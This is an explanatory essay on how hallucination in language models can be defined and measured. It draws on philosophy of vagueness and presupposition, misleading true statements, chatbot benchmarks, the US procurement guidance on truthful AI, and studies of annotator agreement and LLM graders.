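*The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that much legal work, such as answering legal questions and drafting contracts, may have no single accepted ground truth, because it is often difficult to state exactly what the law is when many sources govern the same matter. The paper concludes that in such cases hallucination is practically impossible to measure reliably if it is defined as a departure from ground truth.

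Legal philosophers disagree about whether unsettled legal questions have right answers before a court rules. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases almost always have one, which judges try to discover. On that view, law resembles unsettled science, so a chatbot's answer is already right or wrong and the difficulty is knowing which. H. L. A. Hart thought that existing law sometimes doesn't settle a case and judges then have to make new law. In such cases, a flat statement that an untested clause is enforceable is neither true nor false until a court decides.

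Attributing a legal claim to an authority helps under both views. Anyone with access to the judgment can check whether "The Court of Appeal held that such clauses are void" is true. The workshop paper's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for answers that cite authorities, though it holds for answers that state the law without attribution. Even accurate citations may not be enough for the client to decide whether to sign the contract.

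An answer is much easier to fix when each place has a clear rule. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of its chatbot benchmark. Staff put 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the responses by hand. On questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave a single answer, as though one nation's rule covered the whole UK. Naming the nation makes such an answer correct for everyone, with no risk of false balance.

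Full Fact assesses factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility separately. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratically important questions, so an answer on asylum policy can do badly for being one-sided even if all its claims are accurate. The division is sensible because a single verdict of "correct" would hide the difference between accuracy and balance. The charity wrote the benchmark answers, so its own judgment sets the standard, but it published them with the questions so that others can dispute them.

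None of the models repeated the main misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions, and many of the errors concerned undisputed facts. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, Gemini stated that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but did not subtract those on 1 August itself. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

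The Open Data Institute, which has a benchmark for questions about British public services, recommends keeping answers close to authoritative sources, such as the government website gov.uk. A government is an unusually good authority on its own rules because it makes them. For the same reason, the Scottish government is the authority on matters that Parliament has devolved to Scotland.

### The US government's "truth-seeking" principle

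The US government has tried to make truthfulness a condition of buying language models. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the models that federal agencies buy. On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for applying the order.

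The truth-seeking principle, as quoted in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires models to be truthful when users seek factual information or analysis. It also requires them to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

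The instruction to acknowledge uncertainty suits the question about dark matter better than the one about Crimea, because there is hardly any uncertainty about who controls the peninsula or what each government claims. Whether the instruction applies also depends on which sources count as "reliable". If an agency counts Russian state media as reliable, the information about the referendum is contradictory, but otherwise it may not be. The memorandum does not define "reliable" or "truthful".

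The neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception resembles attribution because it allows judgements that readers can recognise as judgements. But the principle doesn't provide a test for telling a partisan judgement from a factual claim, and people who disagree about a border often also disagree about whether a statement about it is partisan or factual.

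In practice, the guidance regulates vendors' documentation more than their models' answers. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask how developers have instructed the model to respond when information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", and whether a vendor has changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but Vought prescribes no test questions or pass mark, so the agency has to judge for itself whether an output was truthful.

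Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May, made the requirements mandatory throughout the department until further notice. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director of the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

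## Verdicts for vague, presupposing and misleading statements

Suppose a hotel description says an attraction is 10 km away, and a language model's summary calls it "close". Nobody disputes the distance, but no authority decides what counts as close, so "true" and "false" both seem too definite for the summary. Other statements are hard to judge because they presuppose something false, or because they are true but leave readers with a false belief.

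The hotel case comes from *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of short, positive hotel summaries written by language models. The researchers asked annotators to mark errors as "not checkable", "misleading" or "incorrect". The instructions give the 10 km attraction as an example of "misleading", so an annotator who objects to "close" can mark an error without calling the statement false.

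### The sorites paradox

"Close" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but some people are in between, and counting their hairs would not help because our use of the word doesn't set an exact number. As the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), this uncertainty comes from the speaker's indeterminate "habits of language", not from anyone's ignorance.

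Vague words lead to the sorites paradox. Let $C(n)$ mean that an attraction $n$ metres from the hotel is close:

1. $C(100)$ is true.
2. For every $n$, if $C(n)$ is true, then $C(n+1)$ is true.
3. Therefore $C(1{,}000{,}000)$ is true.

The first premise is obvious. The second seems right because one metre can't make the difference between close and not close. But together they imply $C(101)$, then $C(102)$, and, after 999,900 steps, that an attraction 1,000 km away is close. The argument also works in reverse. 1,000 km isn't close, and removing one metre never makes a distance close, so 100 metres isn't close either.

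According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle is usually credited to Eubulides, a 4th-century BC Greek philosopher, and takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic this means that for some $n$, an attraction $n$ metres away is close and one $n+1$ metres away is not. Most theories of vagueness are attempts to avoid that conclusion or make it easier to accept.

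### Four theories of "close"

Suppose all guests have cars, so "close" doesn't vary with their means of transport. The definer decides that anything up to 3 km away is clearly close and anything over 15 km away clearly isn't. Two outputs can then be judged under each of four theories. The first output calls an attraction 10 km away close. The second does the same but adds that another attraction, 9 km away along the same road, is not close.

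| Theory | What the definer records | "Close" at 10 km | "Close" at 10 km but not at 9 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued logic | Two cut-offs, 3 km and 15 km | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Degrees of truth | A number from 0 to 1 for each distance | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Supervaluation | All acceptable cut-offs, here from 3 km to 15 km | Neither true nor false | False |
| Epistemicism | One cut-off, which nobody can know | True or false, but nobody can know which | False |

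Three-valued logic adds the value "indeterminate" for distances between the two cut-offs. The second premise of the paradox is then not true, because some of its instances are indeterminate. The main objection is that this replaces one implausible boundary with two. An attraction 3,000 metres away is close, but whether one 3,001 metres away is close is indeterminate, and one metre still seems too little to make that difference.

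With degrees of truth, "close" becomes gradually less true as the distance increases. The figures in the table assume a straight line from 1 at 3 km to 0 at 15 km:

$$\text{degree} = \frac{15 - d}{12}, \qquad \text{so at } d = 10 \text{ km the degree is } \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.42$$

On a standard version of this theory, each one-metre step in the paradox falls short of full truth by at most 1/12,000, which explains why every step seems acceptable, but the shortfalls add up over thousands of steps. However, nothing in English fixes the degree at 0.42 rather than 0.5, and a different curve would be just as defensible. To count hallucinations, an evaluator also has to choose the degree below which a claim is one, which brings back a sharp boundary.

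Under supervaluation, a claim is true if it holds for every acceptable cut-off for the vague word, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither. The claim that 10 km is "close" holds for a cut-off of 12 km but not for one of 8 km, so it is neither true nor false. The second output is false because no cut-off makes 10 km close and 9 km not close. The first two theories do not capture this inconsistency because they calculate the value of the whole output from the values of its parts.

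Even supervaluation can't detect the inconsistency if the evaluator judges each claim in the output separately. The same problem arises without vague words. In a study of notes on medical consultations, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) report a contradiction between "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". An evaluator without access to the consultation would have to mark each statement "unknown", although, as Reiter points out, one of them must be false. A definition that allows a third verdict therefore needs a separate check for contradictions between claims.

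The main objection to supervaluation is that it makes "There is a last metre that counts as close" true, because the sentence holds for every cut-off, without making it true of any particular metre that it is the last. Supporters reply that the sentence doesn't imply a real boundary, since that would require a particular metre to be the last. Critics find it strange that a claim that something exists can be true when it isn't true of any particular thing.

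Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is a last close metre but we can't know where it is. For Williamson, the way people use the word fixes the boundary, but nobody can know all the facts about that use or how they determine the boundary. This theory keeps classical logic and only two truth values. The evaluator records "unknown", as it would for a fact missing from a database. Even supporters admit that hidden boundaries are hard to believe in. The theory also gives little help with writing a definition, because it implies that a correct verdict function $V$ exists but that nobody could write it down.

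Supervaluation seems the most useful of the four for an evaluation, because it needs only a range of cut-offs and still catches contradictions. The ends of that range are vague too, but moving them slightly changes few verdicts. Supervaluation also suits words with several exact senses. Reiter mentions a claim from a basketball report that one team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some readers took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, so the claim is true without qualification only if it holds on both readings.

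A developer could avoid the problem by making the model write "10 km away" instead of "close". This works for distances but is a poor general rule. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) consider vague words such as "significant" highly desirable in texts that explain large amounts of data. They suggest requiring systems to make no more mistakes with such words than human writers do.

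### Statements that take something for granted

"The present King of France is bald" isn't a borderline case, because France has no king. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell analysed the sentence as the claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. If $K(x)$ means that $x$ is a present King of France and $B(x)$ means that $x$ is bald, this is:

$$\exists x\,\big(K(x) \wedge \forall y\,(K(y) \rightarrow y = x) \wedge B(x)\big)$$

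The formula is false because nothing satisfies $K(x)$. P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that a speaker who uses the sentence takes the king's existence for granted rather than asserting it. Such an assumption is now called a presupposition. Strawson argued that when a presupposition fails, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise.

Calling "The present King of France is bald" false can suggest that he has hair, because the negation, "The present King of France is not bald", also seems to assume that there is a king. This helps explain Strawson's view. Russell addressed this kind of worry by giving the negation two readings. It is false if it means that there is a king with hair, but true if it only denies that there is a bald king. Strawson later accepted that the topic of conversation can affect the verdict. If people are discussing an exhibition,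 "The King of France visited the exhibition" seems plainly false.

The disagreement affects hallucination rates when users ask questions with false premises. Suppose a user asks, "What was Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize for?" and a chatbot replies, "Medicine." Curie won only two. Written out in full, the reply is "Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize was for medicine." Russell would call this false, but Strawson would call it neither true nor false, so a rule that counts only false claims as hallucinations would not count it.

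The definer can avoid choosing between the two philosophers by treating presuppositions as claims. The list of claims for this reply would then include "Marie Curie won a third Nobel Prize", which both philosophers would call false. This approach requires a rule for finding presuppositions, but a definition that covers only explicit assertions would miss an obvious error.

The correct reply is to reject the premise by saying, "She won only two, for physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." No direct answer to the question is correct, so the definition has to assess whole responses to a question and allow corrections among the correct ones. "I don't know" is a harder case. It contains no falsehood, and Kalai and colleagues would count it as valid, but the user may go on believing in a third prize. If the definition is meant to account for the user's beliefs, it should rank this reply below the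 correction.

Some false premises don't affect the answer. If a user asks when Marie Curie, "who was born in Paris", won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, "1911" is right even though she was born in Warsaw. Correcting the birthplace would be helpful, but calling the answer wrong for omitting the correction seems too strict. Other premises are disputed. "Why did Crimea rejoin Russia?" has a false premise according to Ukraine but not according to Russia, so whoever defines correctness must choose an authority before deciding whether the chatbot should correct the user.

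### Descriptions that are good enough

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin thought that "France is hexagonal" might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and that it was a rough description, not a true or false one. A hexagon has exactly six straight sides and France does not, so the problem here isn't vagueness, and all four theories above would make the sentence false in its strict sense.

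Some philosophers of language prefer to call such sentences false but close enough to the truth for the speaker's purpose. The two views lead to the same practical problem, because an evaluator has to know how much inaccuracy the purpose allows. For numbers, the definer can state a rule. If $s$ is the stated number, $r$ the real one and $u$ the unit to which the speaker has rounded, the claim passes when:

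$$|s - r| \leq \frac{u}{2}$$

One hotel description in Schmidtová and colleagues' study puts the hotel 12.1 km from Dubai Mall. A summary that gives the distance as "12 km" passes because 12.1 rounds to 12 at the nearest kilometre. "10 km" is wrong to the nearest kilometre but right to the nearest ten, and a reader can't tell from the number which the writer meant.

There is no similar formula for shapes or figures of speech. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather report containing the phrase "wall-to-wall sunshine" when the data describe a sunny day. A literal reading would count the walls as added information. He recommends interpreting metaphors and irony before asking whether the output follows from the data, but interpreting them takes judgement.

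### True statements that mislead

Thomson and colleagues studied computer-generated reports on basketball games. One report on a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns stated that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the Suns. Thomson and colleagues call this a context error, because the sentence is literally correct but encourages readers to infer that Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

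In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), H. P. Grice argued that listeners draw such inferences because they expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver will infer that the garage is probably open. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. The passer-by can cancel it without contradiction by adding "but it's closed", just as adding "for the Suns" would have cancelled the one in the basketball report.

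People can also use true statements to deceive. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define a half-truth in a logic of belief, intention and communication. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job, expecting her to infer that he will have a stable income. He doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt. Let $\sigma$ be the claim about the job and $\delta$ the claim about the income. John, $a$, tells Mary, $b$, a half-truth if:

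$$C_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge I_aB_b\sigma \wedge \neg B_aB_b\delta \wedge B_aB_b(\sigma \supset \delta) \wedge B_a\neg\delta \wedge \neg C_{ab}\neg\delta \wedge I_aB_b\delta$$

Here $B_a$ means "John believes that", $I_a$ means "John intends that", and $C_{ab}$ means "John communicates to Mary that". Under the first three conditions, John tells Mary about the job, believes what he tells her and intends her to believe it. Under the next two, he doesn't think she already believes his income will be stable, but thinks she will infer it from the job. Under the last three, he believes this conclusion is false, doesn't tell her so, and intends her to believe it.

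This definition is exact, but it depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. van Deemter gives a version that requires neither:

$$C_{ab}\sigma \wedge \neg C_{ab}\delta \wedge B_b(\sigma \rightarrow \delta), \quad \text{where } \sigma \text{ is true and } \delta \text{ is false}$$

The basketball report fits this version regardless of what the system intended. Its claim about the 15 points is true, the unstated conclusion that Thomas played for the Grizzlies is false, and readers believe that the conclusion follows from the claim.

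Omissions can mislead in the same way. In another of van Deemter's examples, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, and listeners infer that there won't be one because they expect a forecast to mention hurricanes. An evaluator who checks only the forecast's claims has nothing to mark as wrong.

### What the reader believes or what the text states

Reiter argues that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. The best argument for his view is that people act on what they believe after reading a text. For example, one automatically generated medical note described a patient who had only been off sick for a few days as "not working". Clinicians in Moramarco and colleagues' study objected that this reads as though the patient is unemployed, and a doctor who read it that way would be misinformed.

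Taken literally, Reiter's rule covers too much. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a gambler concludes that tails is now more likely. The report led to a false belief only through the gambler's own mistake. The rule needs to be limited to inferences that a text invites, and whoever writes the definition then has to describe the reader. For example, the basketball report misleads a newcomer but not a Suns fan, who already knows which team Thomas plays for.

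On a narrower view, an evaluator judges only what the text states, and can check "Thomas scored 15 points" against the statistics without asking who will read it. But it isn't always clear what a text states and what it only implicates. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so "Marie Curie won one Nobel Prize" is false if "one" means "exactly one", but true if it means "at least one" and "and no more" is only an implicature. Linguists disagree about which meaning is right, so evaluators who take the narrow view still have to decide how to read such words.

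It seems best to give misleading statements their own verdict, as Thomson and colleagues and Schmidtová and colleagues do. The evaluator can then decide whether a statement is false without considering the reader, and separately judge whether it would mislead the reader described in the definition. Adding the false and misleading statements together gives Reiter's wider total. In the extract from the Grizzlies report, annotators marked ten errors: eight incorrect names, numbers or words, one context error, and one statement that was too hard to check. That makes eight errors on the narrow view and nine on Reiter's, or ten if the unchecked statement also counts.

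### The effect on an error rate

Extra verdicts describe individual claims better, but most evaluations eventually report a single figure. Suppose that chatbot A makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, 8 are false and 12 are borderline. Chatbot B also makes 100 claims, of which 88 are true, 10 are false and 2 are borderline. Their error rates depend on what the evaluator does with the borderline claims:

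| Borderline claims | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 8/100 = 8% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Drop out of the calculation | 8/88 ≈ 9.1% | 10/98 ≈ 10.2% |
| Count as errors | 20/100 = 20% | 12/100 = 12% |

Chatbot A wins under the first two rules and loses under the third, although neither chatbot's output has changed. An evaluator who likes degrees of truth could count each borderline claim as a fraction $w$ of an error. The two chatbots tie when:

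$$8 + 12w = 10 + 2w, \qquad \text{so } w = 0.2$$

Chatbot A therefore has the lower rate only if a borderline claim counts as less than a fifth of an error. The theories of vagueness do not determine that fraction. An evaluator can publish the three counts so that readers can apply their own rule, and can also report A's error rate as a range from 8 to 20 per cent.

Measured error rates depend on which kinds of problem count as errors. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study, annotators marked 7 per cent of the hotel summaries as containing incorrect information, 19 per cent as containing misleading information and 20 per cent as containing information that they couldn't check. Some summaries contained more than one kind, so the error rate is 7 per cent if only incorrect information counts and 42 per cent if all three kinds do. These figures are unreliable, because experts who checked a sample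 found no actual error in slightly over half of the marked passages.

### How much an error matters

None of these verdicts measures how much harm an error does. Moramarco and colleagues had clinicians mark an error in a medical note as "critical" if it would lead to medico-legal liability. One doctor's note on a mock consultation said that the patient's vomit was mainly bilious (containing bile) and that his wife and children had also been vomiting. The patient had not mentioned bile, and only one of the children had vomited. Both statements were incorrect, but the published example lists only the first as critical.

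The clinicians could also mark an omission as critical. A note that leaves out an important symptom can put the patient at risk even if it contains no false statements. Severity is therefore a separate scale from truth, and adding "serious" to a list that already includes "true", "false" and "borderline" would mix the two.

Schmidtová and colleagues instead graded errors by their likely effect on a travel business, from a customer probably not complaining to a customer probably asking for compensation. Of 60 marked passages, 32 contained no error, 13 had a low impact, 13 medium and 2 high. Incorrect information most often had the more serious effects, followed by information that annotators couldn't check. The grade can also vary between customers. Calling an attraction 10 km away "close" will hardly matter to a guest with a car, but it could ruin the holiday of someone who chose the hotel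 so they could walk there.

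## Testing a definition on annotators and automatic graders

A definition can seem complete to its author and still leave other people unsure how to apply it. To test this, an evaluator has several annotators use the definition to label the same outputs independently, then measures how often their labels match. If the definition required no judgement, the annotators would disagree only by mistake.

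### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two annotators, Chloe and David, check the same 100 answers and each flag 40 as hallucinations:

| | David flags | David passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe flags | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Chloe passes | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 34 + 54 = 88 answers, but they would agree on many answers even if each had picked 40 at random. The chance of both flagging an answer would then be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the chance of both passing it 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which makes 0.52 in total. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then:

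$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.75$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when hallucinations are rare. If Chloe and David had each flagged only 10 answers and still agreed on 88, they would have flagged only 4 of the same answers. Chance agreement would be 0.82, and kappa only 0.33.

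Some recent studies report very high kappa values. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, two annotators labelled the responses of 17 models, with a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question. Their kappa for each model was between 0.94 and 0.98. The average was 0.83 in *Halluverse-M^3*, where two native speakers of each language compared an original text with an edited copy, so they knew where to look. Kappa therefore depends on the instructions, the materials and the annotators together. The same definition could produce a much lower value if annotators had to find the evidence themselves.

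### Slips, gaps and unsettled cases

Kappa measures how much annotators disagree but not why. Thomson and Reiter (2020) looked at the reasons in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. They had three annotators mark and classify the errors in 21 computer-generated basketball reports, and found 418 errors. Agreement on error type was 0.79 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

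Many of the disagreements were slips. At least two of the three annotators chose the same type for 397 of the errors, and all three did for 237. One annotator disagreed on the remaining 160, and in 103 of those cases that annotator had marked no error. When Thomson and Reiter inspected such cases, they found that most were real errors the annotator had missed. Other slips broke a written rule, such as classifying a wrong weekday as an incorrect word when the guidelines treat weekdays as names. Annotators will usually accept a correction when someone points out a slip.

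When the instructions don't cover a case, careful annotators can choose different labels and defend them, and the same disagreement recurs in similar cases. One report contained the claim that a player "led the bench", but he had started the game and played badly. Some annotators counted one error, while others counted two because he was neither a leader nor on the bench. Another rule in the guidelines would settle this, but each added rule makes them harder to follow.

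The disagreement over "frontcourt" is different because nobody had overlooked anything. Some annotators took the word to mean three players, and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped the idea. People who think they know a word may not look it up, and even if everyone had read the glossary, it would have replaced the word's ordinary meaning with a stipulated one, as a threshold of 20 °C would for "warm". When a case has no settled answer, annotators still disagree after rereading the sentence and checking the same facts.

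Extra annotators help with careless mistakes but not with cases where usage is unsettled. If each annotator independently misses a given error 10 per cent of the time, a majority of three will miss it only 2.8 per cent of the time. But suppose that 60 per cent of basketball fans use "frontcourt" for three players. A panel of three fans will vote for the minority usage about 35 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will only estimate that 60 per cent share more accurately.

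Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski gave early evidence of such lasting disagreement in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to an evaluator's task of checking whether a source supports a claim. Disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context.

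### Two formulas for one answer

Most evaluations now use automatic graders, because human annotation is slow and expensive. Thomson and Reiter paid about 30 dollars in wages and fees to have each basketball report annotated. They used the human labels to test an older automatic metric, which extracts names and numbers from a report and compares them with the game data. The metric found only 34 per cent of the number errors and 39 per cent of the name errors.

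Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on language-model graders. They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models answered every question, giving 900 answers to compare with the datasets' short reference answers.

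An evaluator can make this comparison in two ways. Let $y$ be an answer, $C(y)$ the set of its claims and $R$ its reference answers. $R \models c$ means that the reference provides enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. $\text{specific}(c)$ means that $c$ gives a detail that can be checked, such as a name or a date. Each formula gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

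$$h_{\text{faith}}(y) = 1 \iff R \not\models c \text{ for some } c \in C(y)$$

$$h_{\text{fact}}(y) = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C(y) \text{ has } (\text{specific}(c) \wedge \neg \text{true}(c)) \text{ or } R \models \neg c$$

The faithfulness formula classifies an answer as a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. The factual-correctness formula does so only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that is false.

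The two formulas give different results when an answer adds a true detail. In one example, the question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The one-word reference provides no evidence about Victoria, so $h_{\text{faith}} = 1$. The detail is true and doesn't contradict the reference, so $h_{\text{fact}} = 0$. If the model had called Melbourne the capital of Queensland, both formulas would give 1.

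The factual-correctness formula is less formal than it looks because, as Valjakka and colleagues explain, $\text{true}(c)$ means that annotators judge $c$ to be correct under the study's instructions. They give the description of a clear sky as "a shade known as cerulean" as one example of a verifiably correct detail, but "cerulean" is as vague as "close". The formula also counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, even if the reference is wrong.

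One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the reference first and then, where necessary, Wikipedia or a web search, and flagged 401 of them. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Kappa ranged from 0.690 on TruthfulQA to 0.832 on HotpotQA, although each of these figures is based on only about 100 answers.

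### Seven graders and two prompts

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models grade the same answers. With the faithfulness prompt, the grader had to flag any claim that the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. With the factual-correctness prompt, it had to treat missing information differently from contradicted information and accept true additions.

The totals below are sums of the published counts for the three answering models. A false alarm is an answer that the grader flagged and the first annotator passed, and a miss is the reverse.

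| Grader | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) | Correctness prompt: kappa | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 381 | 4 | 0.73 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 255 | 15 | 0.72 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.52 | 172 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 84 | 43 | 0.75 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 181 | 61 | 0.57 | 51 | 136 |
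| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 278 | 48 | 0.51 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 216 | 108 | 0.32 | 26 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, every grader made more false alarms than misses. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 per cent of the answers that the annotator had accepted. The correctness prompt reduced false alarms for all seven graders, but the three small open-weight models missed many more hallucinations. Llama-3-8B missed 65 per cent of them, although it had passed a check on six simple cases, including a right answer with a true addition. A third prompt, which added rules for special cases, did not consistently improve the results.

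The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured prompt for each criterion. For faithfulness, kappa was 0.41 with the short prompt and 0.31 with the structured one. For correctness, it was 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the criterion affected kappa much more than changing the format did.

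Another experiment tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol cut the 140 answers that both annotators had passed to the part that answered the question, which reduced their average length from 48.4 to 15.6 words. Two extractions failed and were excluded. GPT-5-mini then graded both versions of the other 138 answers with the faithfulness prompt, and flagged 73 of the originals but 32 of the shortened versions. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms. They may also explain some of the remaining 32, because the people who checked the extractions did not check whether any additions were left.

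Simpler methods performed worse. ROUGE-L scores how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and BERTScore compares their meanings numerically. With thresholds tuned on part of the data, each reached a kappa of about 0.40. ROUGE-L's errors were mostly missed hallucinations (195 misses and 63 false alarms), while BERTScore's were more evenly split (123 and 146). A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which applied the faithfulness formula almost literally, flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and had a kappa of 0.04. Researchers developing hallucination detectors often use such methods to label answers. Valjakka and colleagues list papers that use ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, so the same answer can be labeled a hallucination in one paper and correct in another.

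The low kappa for GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt doesn't show that it is a poor grader. Valjakka and colleagues had told it to flag unsupported claims, and the answer about Melbourne contains one. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed much more closely with the human labels under the same prompt, perhaps because it followed the instructions less literally. The study did not collect human labels for faithfulness, which would be needed to tell which grader applied that criterion better.

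Graders also did worse on long answers. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. On the complete answers, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the second annotator's 0.83. On the truncated answers, they reached 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the second annotator. Disagreement was also higher on long answers that were complete. These graders disagreed with the first annotator on 4 to 5 per cent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Strong graders therefore seem nearly as reliable as a second person on short factual answers, but this result shouldn't be extended to essays or reports.

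### When rewording changes the result

A small change to a prompt can alter individual results even if the average hardly moves. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the options. For $n$ questions, they define ambiguity as the share of questions on which some pair of prompts produces different answers:

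$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))]$$

Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $x_k$ under prompt $p^i$. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat answered about 35 per cent of questions correctly, with a standard deviation across prompts of less than half a percentage point, but its ambiguity was 60.5 per cent. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but an ambiguity of 31.0 per cent. Both models are old, so current ones may be more stable.

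In one question, a pregnant woman has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Llama3-8B's answer changed with the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which is wrong and has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary score counts both errors the same, but a doctor who asked again could notice only the first.

We can still define when a given output is correct despite prompt multiplicity, because the verdict function $V(x, y)$ takes the output as given. But a statement about a model, such as "this model hallucinates about Lyme disease", has no definite meaning until we specify the prompts and how often the model must be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice at least 80 per cent of the time.

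They used only multiple-choice questions because marking free text usually requires a language-model grader, which can also be sensitive to its prompt. Valjakka and colleagues' results confirm this on a small scale. Their short and structured correctness prompts expressed the same criterion, but GPT-5-mini labelled about 39 of the 900 answers (4.3 per cent) differently under the two prompts. When they repeated the original faithfulness prompt in a separate run, its false alarms rose from 255 to 266. These differences are much smaller than the effect of changing the criterion, but they could reverse the ranking of two chatbots with similar scores.

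### Agreeing on the wrong convention

High agreement shows that annotators apply the same rule, but not that the rule is right. Suppose one pair of annotators labels the answer about Melbourne and hundreds of similar answers by the faithfulness formula, and another pair labels the same answers by the factual-correctness formula. Each pair could reach a kappa of 1, even though the two pairs give opposite labels to every answer with a true addition.

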